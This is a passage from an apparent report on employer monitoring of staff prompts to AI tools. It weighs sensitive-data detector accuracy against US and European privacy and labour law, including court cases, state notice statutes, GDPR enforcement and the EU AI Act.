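| False alarm rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,998 | 190 | 9% | 109 hours |
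| 0.1% | 200 | 190 | 49% | 19.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 20 | 190 | 90% | 10.5 hours |

The share of alerts that are real also depends heavily on how common sensitive prompts are. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found sensitive personal data in 4% of 400,000 scanned documents that tobacco companies had released through litigation. If 4% of prompts were sensitive, about 80% of the original scanner's alerts would be real. Old tobacco documents are very different from prompts, but the share of sensitive prompts in a payroll office might well be closer to 4% than to 0.1%.

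Published tests suggest that detectors can reach a false alarm rate of 0.1% for one type of data at a time. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) compares a detector built at Cisco with three others. Hsu and Berlin set each detector to raise false alarms on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then measured how many identifiers it found in two test collections. In one collection, which covers eight languages, Cisco's detector found 92% of social security numbers and NVIDIA's found 49%. In the other, both found about 98% or more. NVIDIA's detector may have done better there because it was trained on data from that collection.

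If the example company's 200 sensitive prompts all contained social security numbers, and NVIDIA's detector did as badly on them as on the harder collection, it would miss 101. Cisco's lead depends partly on its own definitions, because Hsu and Berlin relabelled both collections so that a number counted only if the surrounding text made clear what it was. Under the harder collection's original labels, both detectors found less than a quarter of the social security numbers.

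The 0.1% limit also applied separately to each type of data. Cisco's detector covers 12 types, so if no conversation triggered more than one false alarm, the detector could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations, slightly more than the 1% in the example.

Other detectors make many more mistakes. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's free detector on 32 benchmarks. On artificial medical texts, it found 82% of the personal data, but only 32% of what it flagged was correct. Those texts were full of personal data, so the share of correct flags would probably be lower for ordinary prompts. Microsoft's open-source Presidio scored lower overall on the same texts. Many of these mistakes have simple causes. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), only about half of the dates of birth that Presidio reported were correct, because it flags every kind of date.

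Detectors most often miss information that is sensitive only in context. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks between AI agents, rules and name-recognition software caught 85% of the easiest category before tuning but only 36% of context-dependent items. A language model then reviewed 60 messages, found 39 of the 40 sensitive ones and wrongly flagged none of the 20 harmless ones. Twenty harmless messages are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a reviewer that wrongly flagged one in ten would still have about a 12% chance of flagging none of them.

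*Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) reports a similar improvement on a larger set of 66 tables with 2,061 columns. Language models first identified the type of data in a column, then used the rest of the table to judge whether it was sensitive, since an address may belong to a person or to an office. This method found 94% of the sensitive columns, compared with 63% for commercial tools, and raised fewer false alarms. It could also work on prompts and reduce the number sent to a human reviewer, but the software would have to read more of what each employee wrote.

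### Whether a prompt is like an address, an email or a private note

Usage metadata from an AI tool is similar to an old web log, and an employer can reasonably treat it as one. The text of a prompt is more like an email, because it goes to an outside company and may contain a client's data. The prompt may also be the only record of how someone produced a piece of work.

People write emails for a reader, who may keep or forward them. In prompts, they try out half-formed ideas, admit that they don't understand something, and ask for drafts they never use. This text is closer to a note to oneself, except that the employer can retrieve it. One conversation can contain both these notes and text written for others, and nobody can separate them without reading the conversation or having software read it.

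For most staff, a sensible starting point is to log usage metadata and use a scanner that warns the employee before a prompt is sent and records only the type of data it found. The warning can prevent a leak, whereas an alert to a reviewer may arrive after the leak has happened. False alarms also do less harm, because only the employee who wrote the prompt has to reread it. If the 200,000 daily prompts came from 20,000 employees, each would see a false warning about once every ten working days. That is probably tolerable, though people who see enough false warnings may start to dismiss real ones.

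Employers are justified in recording an AI agent's actions in more detail, because agents can change files and send messages that affect other people. A list of those actions usually reveals less about the employee than the conversation that led to them.

Storing full content needs a more specific reason, such as a legal duty to keep business communications or an investigation into a particular incident. With a company account, the provider normally stores conversations anyway so that employees can return to them. The employer then mainly has to decide who may open them and when, within legal limits. Eight of GAO's 14 companies read email and web records only after a complaint or another sign of misconduct. That practice suits prompts better than routine searches, which would show reviewers the private questions of many employees who aren't suspected of anything.

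## How United States law permits monitoring after notice

In the United States, most legal limits on opening employees' stored conversations come from the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), a 1986 statute about wiretaps and email. It begins with a broad ban, but its exceptions let an employer that gives clear notice read almost anything on its own systems. State statutes add duties to notify staff, and labour law protects employees who organise. Congress wrote ECPA long before chatbots existed, so lawyers have to argue about prompts largely by analogy with email and pagers.

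### The federal ban and its exceptions

ECPA treats messages in transit and stored messages separately. Title I, which amended an older wiretap law, makes intentionally intercepting an electronic communication a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). Fines can reach $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation, and victims can sue for damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*. Title II, known as the Stored Communications Act, forbids obtaining stored messages by entering a communications service without authorisation. The usual maximum for a first offence is one year in prison, or five if the offender sought commercial advantage or meant to further another crime or tort, according to the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications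 and Transactional Records Access*.

The statute defines intercepting a message as acquiring its contents with a device. A log entry showing that an employee opened ChatGPT at 10:42 reveals no message contents, so the ban does not cover usage metadata. A separate chapter regulates devices that record only metadata, with its own exceptions for consent and for service providers.

Consent is the exception that employers use most. Federal law requires the prior consent of only one party to a communication, and an employee who signs a monitoring policy gives that consent. The exception does not apply if the interceptor is acting to commit a crime or tort. Some states, including California, require every party's consent. The notice must also describe the monitoring that the employer actually does. In *Deal v. Spears* (1992), the owners of an Arkansas shop had told an employee that they might monitor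 her calls, then secretly recorded 22 hours of them. A federal appeals court held that a warning of possible monitoring did not amount to consent.

The exception for service providers is narrow for messages in transit and broad for stored ones. Title I lets a provider's staff intercept a message only in the normal course of their work, and only when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. Title II exempts any access that the provider authorises, whatever the reason. An employer that runs its own mail server is a provider, so it needs a stronger justification to copy an email as it arrives than to open it a minute later.

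The exception for ordinary business use grew out of telephone monitoring. An employer may listen to calls for purposes such as quality control, but a 1983 decision held that it must stop once it realises a call is personal. Nord and colleagues expected courts to apply a similar limit to email, though no court had examined the question thoroughly by 2006. The limit is hard to apply to software, because a program that copies a whole prompt has already captured the personal part before anyone can decide to stop. It is also unclear how far the exception covers automated scanning. Google claimed this kind of exemption for scanning Gmail messages to target advertising, according to JD Supra's *Google's Scanning of Emails*, and in 2013 a federal judge refused to dismiss the wiretap claims against the company.

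### What four court cases allow

In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), the case over Pillsbury's broken promise of confidential email, Smyth had emailed his supervisor from home, using violent language about "backstabbing" colleagues and mocking the company's holiday party. The court accepted for the sake of argument that Pillsbury had made the promise, but still found no reasonable expectation of privacy. According to Samson's *Michael A. Smyth v. The Pillsbury Company*, the court reasoned that Smyth had chosen to send the comments to another person over a system that the whole company apparently used. It contrasted this with a urine test, which forces an employee to disclose something personal.

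Nord and colleagues present *Smyth* as an example of consent under ECPA, on the theory that the supervisor who received the messages agreed to their retrieval. But the court relied on Pennsylvania privacy law, so the case is weak authority on the federal statute. A single trial judge decided it, and other courts need not follow the decision. Its reasoning applies only partly to AI prompts. An employee who types a prompt is not writing to a colleague, and if the employer requires staff to use AI, their disclosures are less voluntary than Smyth's remarks.

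The rule on stored email is clearer in *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co* (2003), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Richard Fraser was an independent agent who sold policies only for Nationwide. He drafted letters asking two competitors whether they would like to take over the customers of dissatisfied agents, though he said he never sent the letters. Nationwide searched its main file server for his email and ended his contract. Fraser maintained that it did so because he had reported the company to the state's attorney general.

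The court found no interception because Nationwide had opened the messages after their transmission. Every federal appeals court to consider the question had held that an interception must happen during transmission. The court then assumed that the Stored Communications Act protected the messages, but held that the search was exempt because Nationwide administered the system that stored them. Under this reading, an employer can search its own server without consent or a good reason, so Nationwide's motive made no difference to the ECPA claim.

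Government employers must also obey the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches but does not bind private companies. The U.S. Supreme Court case *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) concerned Jeff Quon, a police sergeant to whom the city of Ontario, California, had issued a pager. Quon had signed a policy that disclaimed any expectation of privacy in email and internet use, and a lieutenant told officers that it covered pager messages too. But the lieutenant also told Quon that he did not intend to audit messages if Quon paid the fees for exceeding the monthly character limit, which Quon did several times. The police chief later obtained transcripts to find out whether the limit was too low for police business. The transcripts showed that in August 2002 Quon had sent or received 456 messages during work hours, of which at most 57 concerned work.

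The Court assumed, without deciding, that Quon had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and upheld the search anyway. The chief had a legitimate purpose and requested only two months of messages, and an investigator removed those Quon had sent off duty. A lower court had objected that the city could have asked Quon to redact the personal messages himself. The Supreme Court replied that a search need not be the least intrusive one available. European law gives more weight to whether a less intrusive method was available. The Court also declined to set a general rule on privacy in employers' devices while the technology and workplace habits were still changing.

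*Quon* therefore did not settle what a written policy does to an employee's privacy. The lower court had also held that the pager company broke the Stored Communications Act by giving the transcripts to the city, even though the city was the subscriber, and the Supreme Court did not review that ruling.

In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency, Inc.* (2010), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employer's monitoring notice did not entitle it to read an employee's emails with her lawyer. In December 2007 Marina Stengart, a nursing executive at a home-care company, used her company laptop to write to her lawyer through a password-protected Yahoo account. She did not save the password, but the browser automatically stored copies of the pages she viewed. After she left and sued for discrimination, the company's experts recovered seven or eight of the emails from the hard drive, and its lawyers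 read and used them.

The company's policy claimed a right to review everything on its "media systems and services". A trial judge found this sufficient, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The policy never defined the phrase, did not mention personal accounts, and did not warn that the laptop kept copies. It also said that email was not private, yet allowed occasional personal use. The court concluded that Stengart could reasonably expect her messages to stay private, and that the company's lawyers had broken a professional rule by reading them without promptly notifying her side.

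Jones Day's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Detailed Notice in Employer Electronic Communications Policies* (2010) explains that, according to the court, an employer could not enforce a policy of reading employees' messages to their lawyers, even if it banned all personal use and warned unambiguously that it could read those messages. An employer may still discipline someone who spends the day on personal email, because it can do that without reading what the person wrote to a lawyer.

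This protection depends heavily on the account and the state. A California appellate court later found no privilege in emails Gina Holmes sent her lawyer from a company computer, according to Fisher Phillips' *Cyber Privacy Wars*. Holmes had used her employer's email account, whereas Stengart had used her own.

### State notice laws and recent bills

Neither ECPA nor any of these cases requires a private employer to announce that it monitors staff, but Connecticut, Delaware and New York do.

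| State | How an employer must give notice | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Written notice of the types of monitoring and, since October 2026, of the specific places on its premises where monitoring may occur. A conspicuous poster is enough. | $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second, $3,000 for each later one |
| Delaware | A notice on every day that an employee uses company email or internet access, or a single notice that the employee acknowledges | $100 for each violation |
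| New York | Written notice on hiring, which the employee acknowledges, and a posted copy | The same as in Connecticut |

None of the three laws lets employees veto monitoring or limits what an employer may collect after giving notice. New York and Delaware exempt systems that manage the type or volume of traffic, do not target a particular person, and serve only to maintain or protect the computer system. A virus scanner easily fits this exemption, but a store of prompts under each employee's name probably does not.

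Connecticut's 2026 amendment does not fit AI tools well. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026) kept the older definition of electronic monitoring as the collection of information "on an employer's premises". An employer could argue that this excludes a prompt that an employee types at home and an AI provider stores in its data centre. The new duty to name locations helps people who want to know where the cameras are, but it is of little use to employees typing into a chatbot. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) still advises employers to review whether their notices cover chatbots and AI note-taking tools.

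Connecticut employers may monitor without notice if they have reasonable grounds to suspect unlawful conduct or a hostile work environment, and monitoring may produce evidence of that conduct or environment. Since October, they have had to explain this exception in plain language to new employees before they start work.

Workplace Privacy Report also lists California, Maine and New Jersey among the states with a notice, acknowledgment or consent rule. Maine's bill, which the legislature passed in 2025, requires notice and lets employees refuse to install data-collecting software on their own devices, so it could affect staff who use AI on personal phones.

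California came close to going further. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems used in employment decisions and barred them from relying solely on such systems to discipline or dismiss anyone. The bill would have applied to prompt logs only if an employer fed them into such a system. AB 1221, which would have required 30 days' notice before an employer introduced a workplace surveillance tool, did not reach the governor that year. Since 2020, however, the state's consumer privacy law has required larger businesses to tell employees what personal information they collect and why, and since 2023 employees have also been able to ask for a copy. This lets them find out what a prompt log contains, which the New York notice does not.

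### How labour law limits monitoring

The National Labor Relations Board enforces the right of most private-sector employees to organise and to act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. It forbids employers to spy on such activity or to give employees the impression that they are being spied on. Consent to monitoring is no defence, so an employer that may lawfully store every prompt can still break labour law by searching them for the word "union".

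The Board has repeatedly changed its position on whether staff may use company systems to organise. In *Register Guard* (2007), it let employers ban non-work email, provided they did not single out union messages. In *Purple Communications* (2014), it reversed this and presumed that employees with work email could use it to organise outside working time. In *Caesars Entertainment* (2019), it returned to the earlier rule, with an exception where staff have no other reasonable way to communicate. If the Board treats AI tools like email, an employer may limit its licensed chatbot to business use, but an employer that lets staff plan holidays with the chatbot may not punish an employee for using it to draft a petition about wages.

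The Board's test for written work rules comes from its 2023 *Stericycle* decision. The Board's general counsel, who brings cases before it, must first show that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from exercising their rights. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job and is thinking of acting with colleagues. If the general counsel makes that showing, the employer must prove that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that a narrower rule could not serve.

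The rewritten AI clause for the imaginary insurer could fail this test. It bars staff from entering information about "a person's health, pay or discipline" into any AI tool without approval. An employee who wanted help comparing her own pay with a colleague's could reasonably think the clause forbade her to ask an AI tool. A narrower version would cover only records about other people that staff can see because of their jobs, and would state that employees may discuss their own pay and conditions.

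In 2022 the general counsel urged the Board to treat intrusive monitoring as presumptively unlawful, but the Board never adopted the proposal, and an acting successor withdrew it in February 2025. For most of 2025 the Board had too few members to decide cases, and it regained enough that December. By custom it overturns precedent only with three votes, and its new majority had only two members, so *Stericycle* was still the governing test at the start of 2026. The test may not be permanent, since the Board has often reversed itself on email.

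### Company accounts, personal accounts and text in transit

The employer's position is strong on a company account, but it rests on several arguments. The conversations are stored on the AI provider's computers, so *Fraser*, which concerned a server the employer ran itself, does not strictly apply. The Stored Communications Act exempts access that the provider authorises, and providers authorise administrators by giving them export tools. Nord and colleagues argued similarly in 2006 that, for outside email services, courts would probably protect an employer that was "providing" the provider.

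The Act also restricts what the provider may hand over. A company that stores or processes data for a customer may disclose it with the subscriber's consent, and on a company account the subscriber is the employer. Under the Act's text, this rule covers only providers that may not use the contents for other services, so OpenAI's default of not training on business data helps to bring its company accounts under it. But if a court treated a chatbot as a messaging service, as the lower court in *Quon* treated the pager company, the provider would need consent from the sender or the recipient instead, though it might argue that it was itself the recipient. An employer can avoid most of this uncertainty with a signed policy that specifies the AI tool and who may read the conversations.

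A password may not keep part of a work account private. In *McLaren v. Microsoft* (1999), Microsoft broke into a password-protected folder in an employee's work mailbox during a harassment investigation, and a Texas court found no reasonable expectation of privacy there. A PIN-protected ChatGPT conversation on an account the employer pays for looks very similar.

A personal account on a company laptop is closer to *Stengart*. Owning the laptop does not authorise an employer to log in to the employee's account, for example with a password saved in the browser, and logging in without permission from the employee or the provider risks breaking the Stored Communications Act. It is less clear whether the employer may read copies of conversations that the account leaves on the laptop. The *Stengart* court's criticisms of the employer's policy suggest that a policy should expressly mention personal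 AI accounts and warn that the laptop may keep such copies. Even after that warning, it is uncertain whether a court would protect a prompt about a diagnosis. Jones Day predicted in 2010 that employees would try to extend the decision to health information and union membership, but the court's strongest reasoning concerned communications with lawyers, which would not include prompts to a chatbot.

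The interception ban applies most directly to software that captures text on its way to an outside chatbot. A proxy that decrypts a prompt and stores its text acquires the contents during transmission. The employer therefore needs an exception, and under federal law the employee's consent is enough, even for a personal account. In states that require everyone's consent, the employer would have to argue that the chatbot company also consented or did not count as a party under the law.

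The ban on interception is less certain to apply when software on the device reads a prompt before the browser sends it. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal trial court dismissed a wiretap charge over a keystroke recorder because the device captured signals between a keyboard and its own computer. That reasoning could cover a tool that inspects pasted text, though a higher court might reject it. Discarding the text and keeping only a record such as "tax number found" is less intrusive, but the Gmail litigation suggests that automated reading can still count as interception. Because a clear notice is easy to give, an employer would be unwise to rely on either argument.

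### Is notice only a formality?

Critics can object that the notices don't show how closely an employer monitors. New York's statute has employers warn that communications may be "subject to monitoring at any and all times", which is true of a company that checks its logs once a year and of one that reads every prompt. The Connecticut Department of Labor has offered a sample poster with a box for "Computer", which an employer could tick whether it kept a list of visited sites or full transcripts of every chatbot conversation. The state will probably update the poster for the 2026 law, according to Wiggin and Dana's *New Connecticut Law Targets Employee Monitoring and Surveillance Practices*, but the law does not require the poster to distinguish between the two.

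The penalties are also weak deterrents. Connecticut's maximum penalties, $500 for a first offence and $1,000 for a second, have not changed since the 1998 bill described in FindLaw's *Notice of Electronic Monitoring*, although prices have roughly doubled. Employees also have little bargaining power over a notice they must acknowledge to start work. The notice then weakens any later privacy claim because, as the Supreme Court observed in *Quon*, employers' policies help shape what employees can reasonably expect.

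Defenders of notice reply that it gives both sides certainty. It plainly does for employers, who can lose a case if their warnings are vague, as *Deal* and *Stengart* show. Whether it does for employees depends on how detailed the notice is. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advises people to expect some monitoring on any work-issued machine. Someone who already follows that advice learns almost nothing from a notice that monitoring "may" occur. They could act on a notice saying that the company keeps the full text of Copilot conversations for a year, that only two named teams may open them, and that it doesn't record personal accounts. After reading it, the employee wondering whether to resign would know to ask the question somewhere else.

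American law lets employers write that second kind of notice but gives them little reason to, apart from New Jersey's decision on lawyers' emails. A broad warning protects employers in more situations and stays accurate if they later record more. The critics are therefore largely right about the notices these statutes require, though not about notice in general.

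## How European law limits monitoring by purpose and proportion

In the United States, an employer that gives detailed notice may usually read what its staff type on company accounts. In Europe, the employer must also have a specific reason to collect the data and must collect no more than that reason justifies, even if every employee has signed the policy.

These requirements come from two bodies of law. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty covering 46 countries including the United Kingdom, protects private life and correspondence. The Convention binds governments, so an employee who loses in the national courts can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that those courts failed to protect them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, binds employers directly. The United Kingdom kept its own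 version after leaving the EU.

### From Halford to Copland

The first important case was *Halford v. United Kingdom* (1997). Alison Halford, an assistant chief constable in Merseyside, was pursuing a sex discrimination claim against her police force. The European Court of Human Rights found it reasonably likely that the force had intercepted calls on her office phones to help it defend the claim. The British government argued that an employer could monitor calls on its own phones without telling the people who used them. The court disagreed because nobody had warned Halford, so she could reasonably expect her calls to be private. It also found that no British law regulated interception on an internal phone system.

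After *Halford*, it seemed that employers might remove the expectation of privacy simply by warning staff. The case concerned what people said on the phone, which left the status of records uncertain. *Copland v. United Kingdom* (2007) dealt with records. A state-run college in Wales had checked Lynette Copland's phone bills, the websites she visited and when, and the addresses and dates of her emails. The government said the college had not read or listened to any content. The court still found a breach, because the college had collected and stored the information without her knowledge and no law authorised it to do so.

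Usage metadata from an AI tool is therefore likely to fall under Article 8, although the American ban on interception does not cover it. *Copland* left open whether employers could sometimes justify monitoring, and it did not forbid them to keep such records. For ten years, employers had no detailed test for when monitoring was justified.

### Bărbulescu and the six factors

The test came from a dispute over an instant messaging account. Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer at a private company in Bucharest, which had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. The company's rules banned personal use of computers but did not mention monitoring. In July 2007 it told staff in a notice that it had dismissed an employee partly for private internet use, and warned, "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished!" Bărbulescu signed the notice between 3 and 13 July.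 The company recorded his messages in real time from 5 to 13 July, so the recording may have started before he read the warning.

On 13 July, at 4.30 p.m., the company showed him charts of his internet use and asked him to explain it. He replied in writing that he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes later the company produced a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August. A Bucharest court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that reading the messages was the only way to check his denial, although the company had recorded them before he denied anything.

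A chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in 2016, by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that rehears important cases, reversed the decision by eleven votes to six, according to the court's press release, *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017). The Grand Chamber's judgment, *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), sets out six factors that national courts should consider and explains how the Romanian courts had neglected them.

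| Factor | What a court should ask | What went wrong in Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | Did the employer explain the nature of the monitoring clearly and in advance? | The courts never established whether Bărbulescu knew of it beforehand. He apparently had no warning that the company might read his messages. |
| Extent of intrusion | Did it monitor traffic or content, all messages or some, for how long, and how many people saw the results? | The company recorded every message in real time. The courts did not examine this. |
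| Legitimate reasons | Does the reason justify the monitoring? Reading content needs a weightier one. | One court mentioned viruses, legal liability and trade secrets, but nobody suggested that Bărbulescu had created such a risk. |
| Less intrusive means | Could the employer have achieved its aim without reading the full content? | The courts did not examine this sufficiently. |
| Consequences | What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results for its declared aim? | Bărbulescu lost his job, the severest penalty, and the courts gave this no weight. |
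| Safeguards | Did protections exist, especially against reading content without warning? | The courts never established when the company had opened the messages. |

The court did not assign weights to the factors or say how many an employer must satisfy. It also gave governments wide latitude in regulating workplace communications. Chatzinikolaou (2017), a researcher at Ghent University, cautioned that how much employees could relax would depend on the grounds for the ruling. The caution was sensible because the Grand Chamber faulted the Romanian courts for poor reasoning and did not hold that the company could never have justified its actions.

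The Grand Chamber accepted that Bărbulescu knew personal use was banned, and doubted how much privacy he could still reasonably expect. It protected his messages anyway, because "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". A policy telling staff to use an AI tool only for work therefore does not entitle the employer to read everything they type into it. It is less clear whether a prompt counts as "correspondence", because the employee may not be writing to a person. This may matter little in practice, since the court has also protected information about a person's internet use.

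The French government told the Grand Chamber that, under Court of Cassation case law, French courts presume anything on an employer's equipment is professional unless the employee clearly labels it personal. An employer that wants to open labelled material can ask a court to send a bailiff. In *McLaren*, by contrast, a Texas court gave no weight to the password on an employee's mail folder. Labels would work less well for prompts, because few people label a chatbot conversation, and a work conversation can turn personal halfway through.

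### What data protection law adds

Under the GDPR, an employer needs one of six legal grounds to collect personal data, including logs tied to a user account. European regulators rarely accept consent from employees as that ground, although American employers rely on it whenever staff sign a monitoring policy. In their joint 2017 opinion on data processing at work, the regulators reasoned that employees depend on their employer and can seldom refuse freely. Consent is valid only if employees can refuse without negative consequences, which is hardly true of a form they must sign to start a job. Britain's ICO took the same view in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers.

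Most private employers therefore rely on the ground of legitimate interests, which has three steps. The employer identifies a real interest, shows that the processing is necessary for it, and weighs that interest against the employee's interests and rights. Protecting clients' files would pass the first step easily. The second is harder, because an employer that could protect the files by blocking uploads may not need to store conversations. Public authorities cannot use this ground for their official tasks, so a city council would need another, usually a public task with a basis in law.

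A separate principle, data minimisation, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. The regulators' 2017 opinion favoured preventing misuse over detecting it, for example by blocking certain websites instead of recording who visits them. The regulators also accepted that employers may have good reason to scan outgoing email with DLP software, but worried that false alarms could expose harmless private messages to a reviewer. They recommended telling staff what triggers the software and warning the sender before a flagged message goes out, so that the sender can cancel it. Although the opinion predates chatbots, both recommendations transfer easily to prompts, because an AI tool differs from the email example mainly in where the text is going.

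Special category data is the most awkward problem for full prompt logs. The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals a person's health, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation, among other things. An employer's legitimate interests are not enough to justify processing such data. The employer must also meet one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent or the defence of a legal claim. Prompts contain such data without anyone planning it, for example when an employee asks about a diagnosis or a team leader pastes in a colleague's sick note.

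In a 2023 case about Meta, the owner of Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, even one sensitive item puts the whole set under the ban on processing sensitive data, unless an exception applies. A log of every prompt closely fits this description. Taken literally, the rule would also cover most companies' email archives, so courts may read it more narrowly for employers. An employer that stores everything still takes on a legal risk that an employer storing only a flag such as "tax number found" largely avoids.

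Employers must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the system, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and lists the risks and the measures against them. Under the ICO's guidance, close monitoring such as keystroke logging requires one. The assessment is worth doing before buying a tool, because the default settings may collect more than the employer can justify. Dutch employers also need their works council's consent to a monitoring system.

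The GDPR gives employees a right to a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them. An employee could request their prompt log, including any reviewer's notes attached to it. Answering such requests from thousands of staff would be expensive, so employers have a practical reason to store less.

British law has changed slightly since 2023. The ICO has updated its guidance on automated decisions to clarify when a human is meaningfully involved, according to the UK government's 2026 consultation paper on monitoring. An employer whose software automatically suspended people's AI accounts and started disciplinary action would need to read both the new guidance and the old.

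### French fines and a Dutch dismissal

The clearest examples of enforcement come from France, where the data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024. The company's software registered employees as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse use, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). The software also took regular screenshots, and the company could deduct pay for unexplained inactivity. Two cameras continuously recorded images and sound, including in areas where staff took breaks.

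The company replied that the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had told staff about the software orally, according to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*. But Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) reports that the CNIL found the software had run on some employees' computers from September 2021 to October 2022. Oral notice was a weak defence too, because nobody can later check what an employer said. The CNIL also rejected remote work as an excuse for permanent surveillance, according to Botchorichvili's *France*.

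The table compares this fine with three others. The amounts are those the CNIL originally set.

| Employer | Fine | What the CNIL objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Uniontrad, a translation firm with nine employees | €20,000, 2019 | Constant filming of staff at their desks |
| Amazon's French warehouse company | €32 million, December 2023 | A system that tracked workers' activity and performance through their scanners |
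| A property company | €40,000, December 2024 | Inactivity tracking and constant recording of images and sound |
| Samaritaine, a Paris department store | €100,000, September 2025 | Cameras hidden in storerooms |

Uniontrad had received two warnings before its fine, according to Ius Laboris' *EUR 20,000 penalty imposed for an excessive video monitoring of employees* (2019). Samaritaine had a legitimate reason to act, since thefts from its storerooms were rising, but that did not excuse its choice of method. It collected more than it needed and did not involve its data protection officer, whose job was to advise on such plans, according to *Hidden cameras*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators.

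Amazon's fine matters most for AI logs because it mainly concerned data about the work itself, not camera footage or private messages. Warehouse staff carried scanners that reported each task in real time, and the CNIL found this surveillance "excessively intrusive", according to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024), a French government information page. The fine was about 3% of the company's 2021 turnover. An employer that ranked staff by prompts per hour would collect less data than Amazon did, but for a similar purpose.

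These cases do not show that fines are common. In 2021, Dutch members of parliament asked how many employers the country's regulator had confronted over staff monitoring since the pandemic began. The government said there had been one, according to Tweede Kamer records. The regulator had explained the rules to that employer in a conversation. Amazon's case took four years from the first complaints. For most employers, a more immediate danger is losing a dismissal case.

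That happened to EControls Europe, a Dutch technology company, on 7 July 2026. Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal* describes how the company came to suspect a finance and IT manager who often worked from home, with its agreement, because his partner was seriously ill. He had good appraisals and a pay rise at the start of the year. Then the accountant and the national statistics office each sent a routine reminder letter about overdue paperwork. Without asking him about the letters, the company secretly analysed a month of his login and logout times, calculated that he was about 29 hours short, and dismissed him on the spot.

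The court in The Hague set the dismissal aside. Checking whether people work their hours can be a legitimate interest, but late paperwork gave no specific reason to suspect that the employee was working too few. The homeworking policy did not mention that the company might use his login data this way. A manager testified that the company had avoided talking to him because he might then change his behaviour. The judge rejected this reason because an employer should want such a conversation to improve behaviour.

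The data was also weak evidence. The court's own count was about 27 hours, or just over an hour per working day, and the employee may have spent some of that time on phone calls, planning or other offline work. The privacy breach did not automatically exclude the login data, but it made the investigation less convincing. The company had to pay €60,000 in compensation, another €11,544 for ending the contract without proper notice, and the statutory severance payment.

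The proportionality test covers metadata such as login times, so an employer must meet it even when it doesn't monitor content. The same reasoning would apply if a manager saw that an employee had not opened the company's AI assistant for a week and concluded that they weren't working, when the employee may prefer to write without it.

Secret or targeted checks can be lawful. In December 2025 another Dutch court accepted an IT investigation of an employee who had threatened to leak company data and had been reported by a colleague for possible misuse. The court distinguished it from an untargeted search for wrongdoing because the employer had a concrete reason to look. For prompt logs, a credible report that someone uploaded a customer database would be a concrete reason, but a vague feeling that someone is distracted would not.

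### What the EU AI Act adds

The GDPR covers prompt logs whether or not any AI analyses them. The EU AI Act is a separate law that matters mainly when the monitoring software itself uses AI. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed some of the Act's workplace rules and softened another.

| Rule | What it means for employers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Employers may not use AI to infer staff's emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons | Since 2 February 2025 |
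| AI literacy | Employers that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it | Since 2 February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| High-risk systems | Duties for AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers, including telling staff and their representatives before using it | From 2 December 2027 |

The literacy rule originally required employers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. European trade unions objected that it weakened one of the Act's few provisions on the workplace, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. The change makes little practical difference to an employer writing an AI policy, because training staff is still the best way to show that they knew the rules.

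The high-risk category covers AI intended to decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to individual behaviour, or monitor and evaluate how people perform and behave. It does not cover an employee's use of a chatbot to draft a letter. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the category also covers AI used for these purposes on freelancers.

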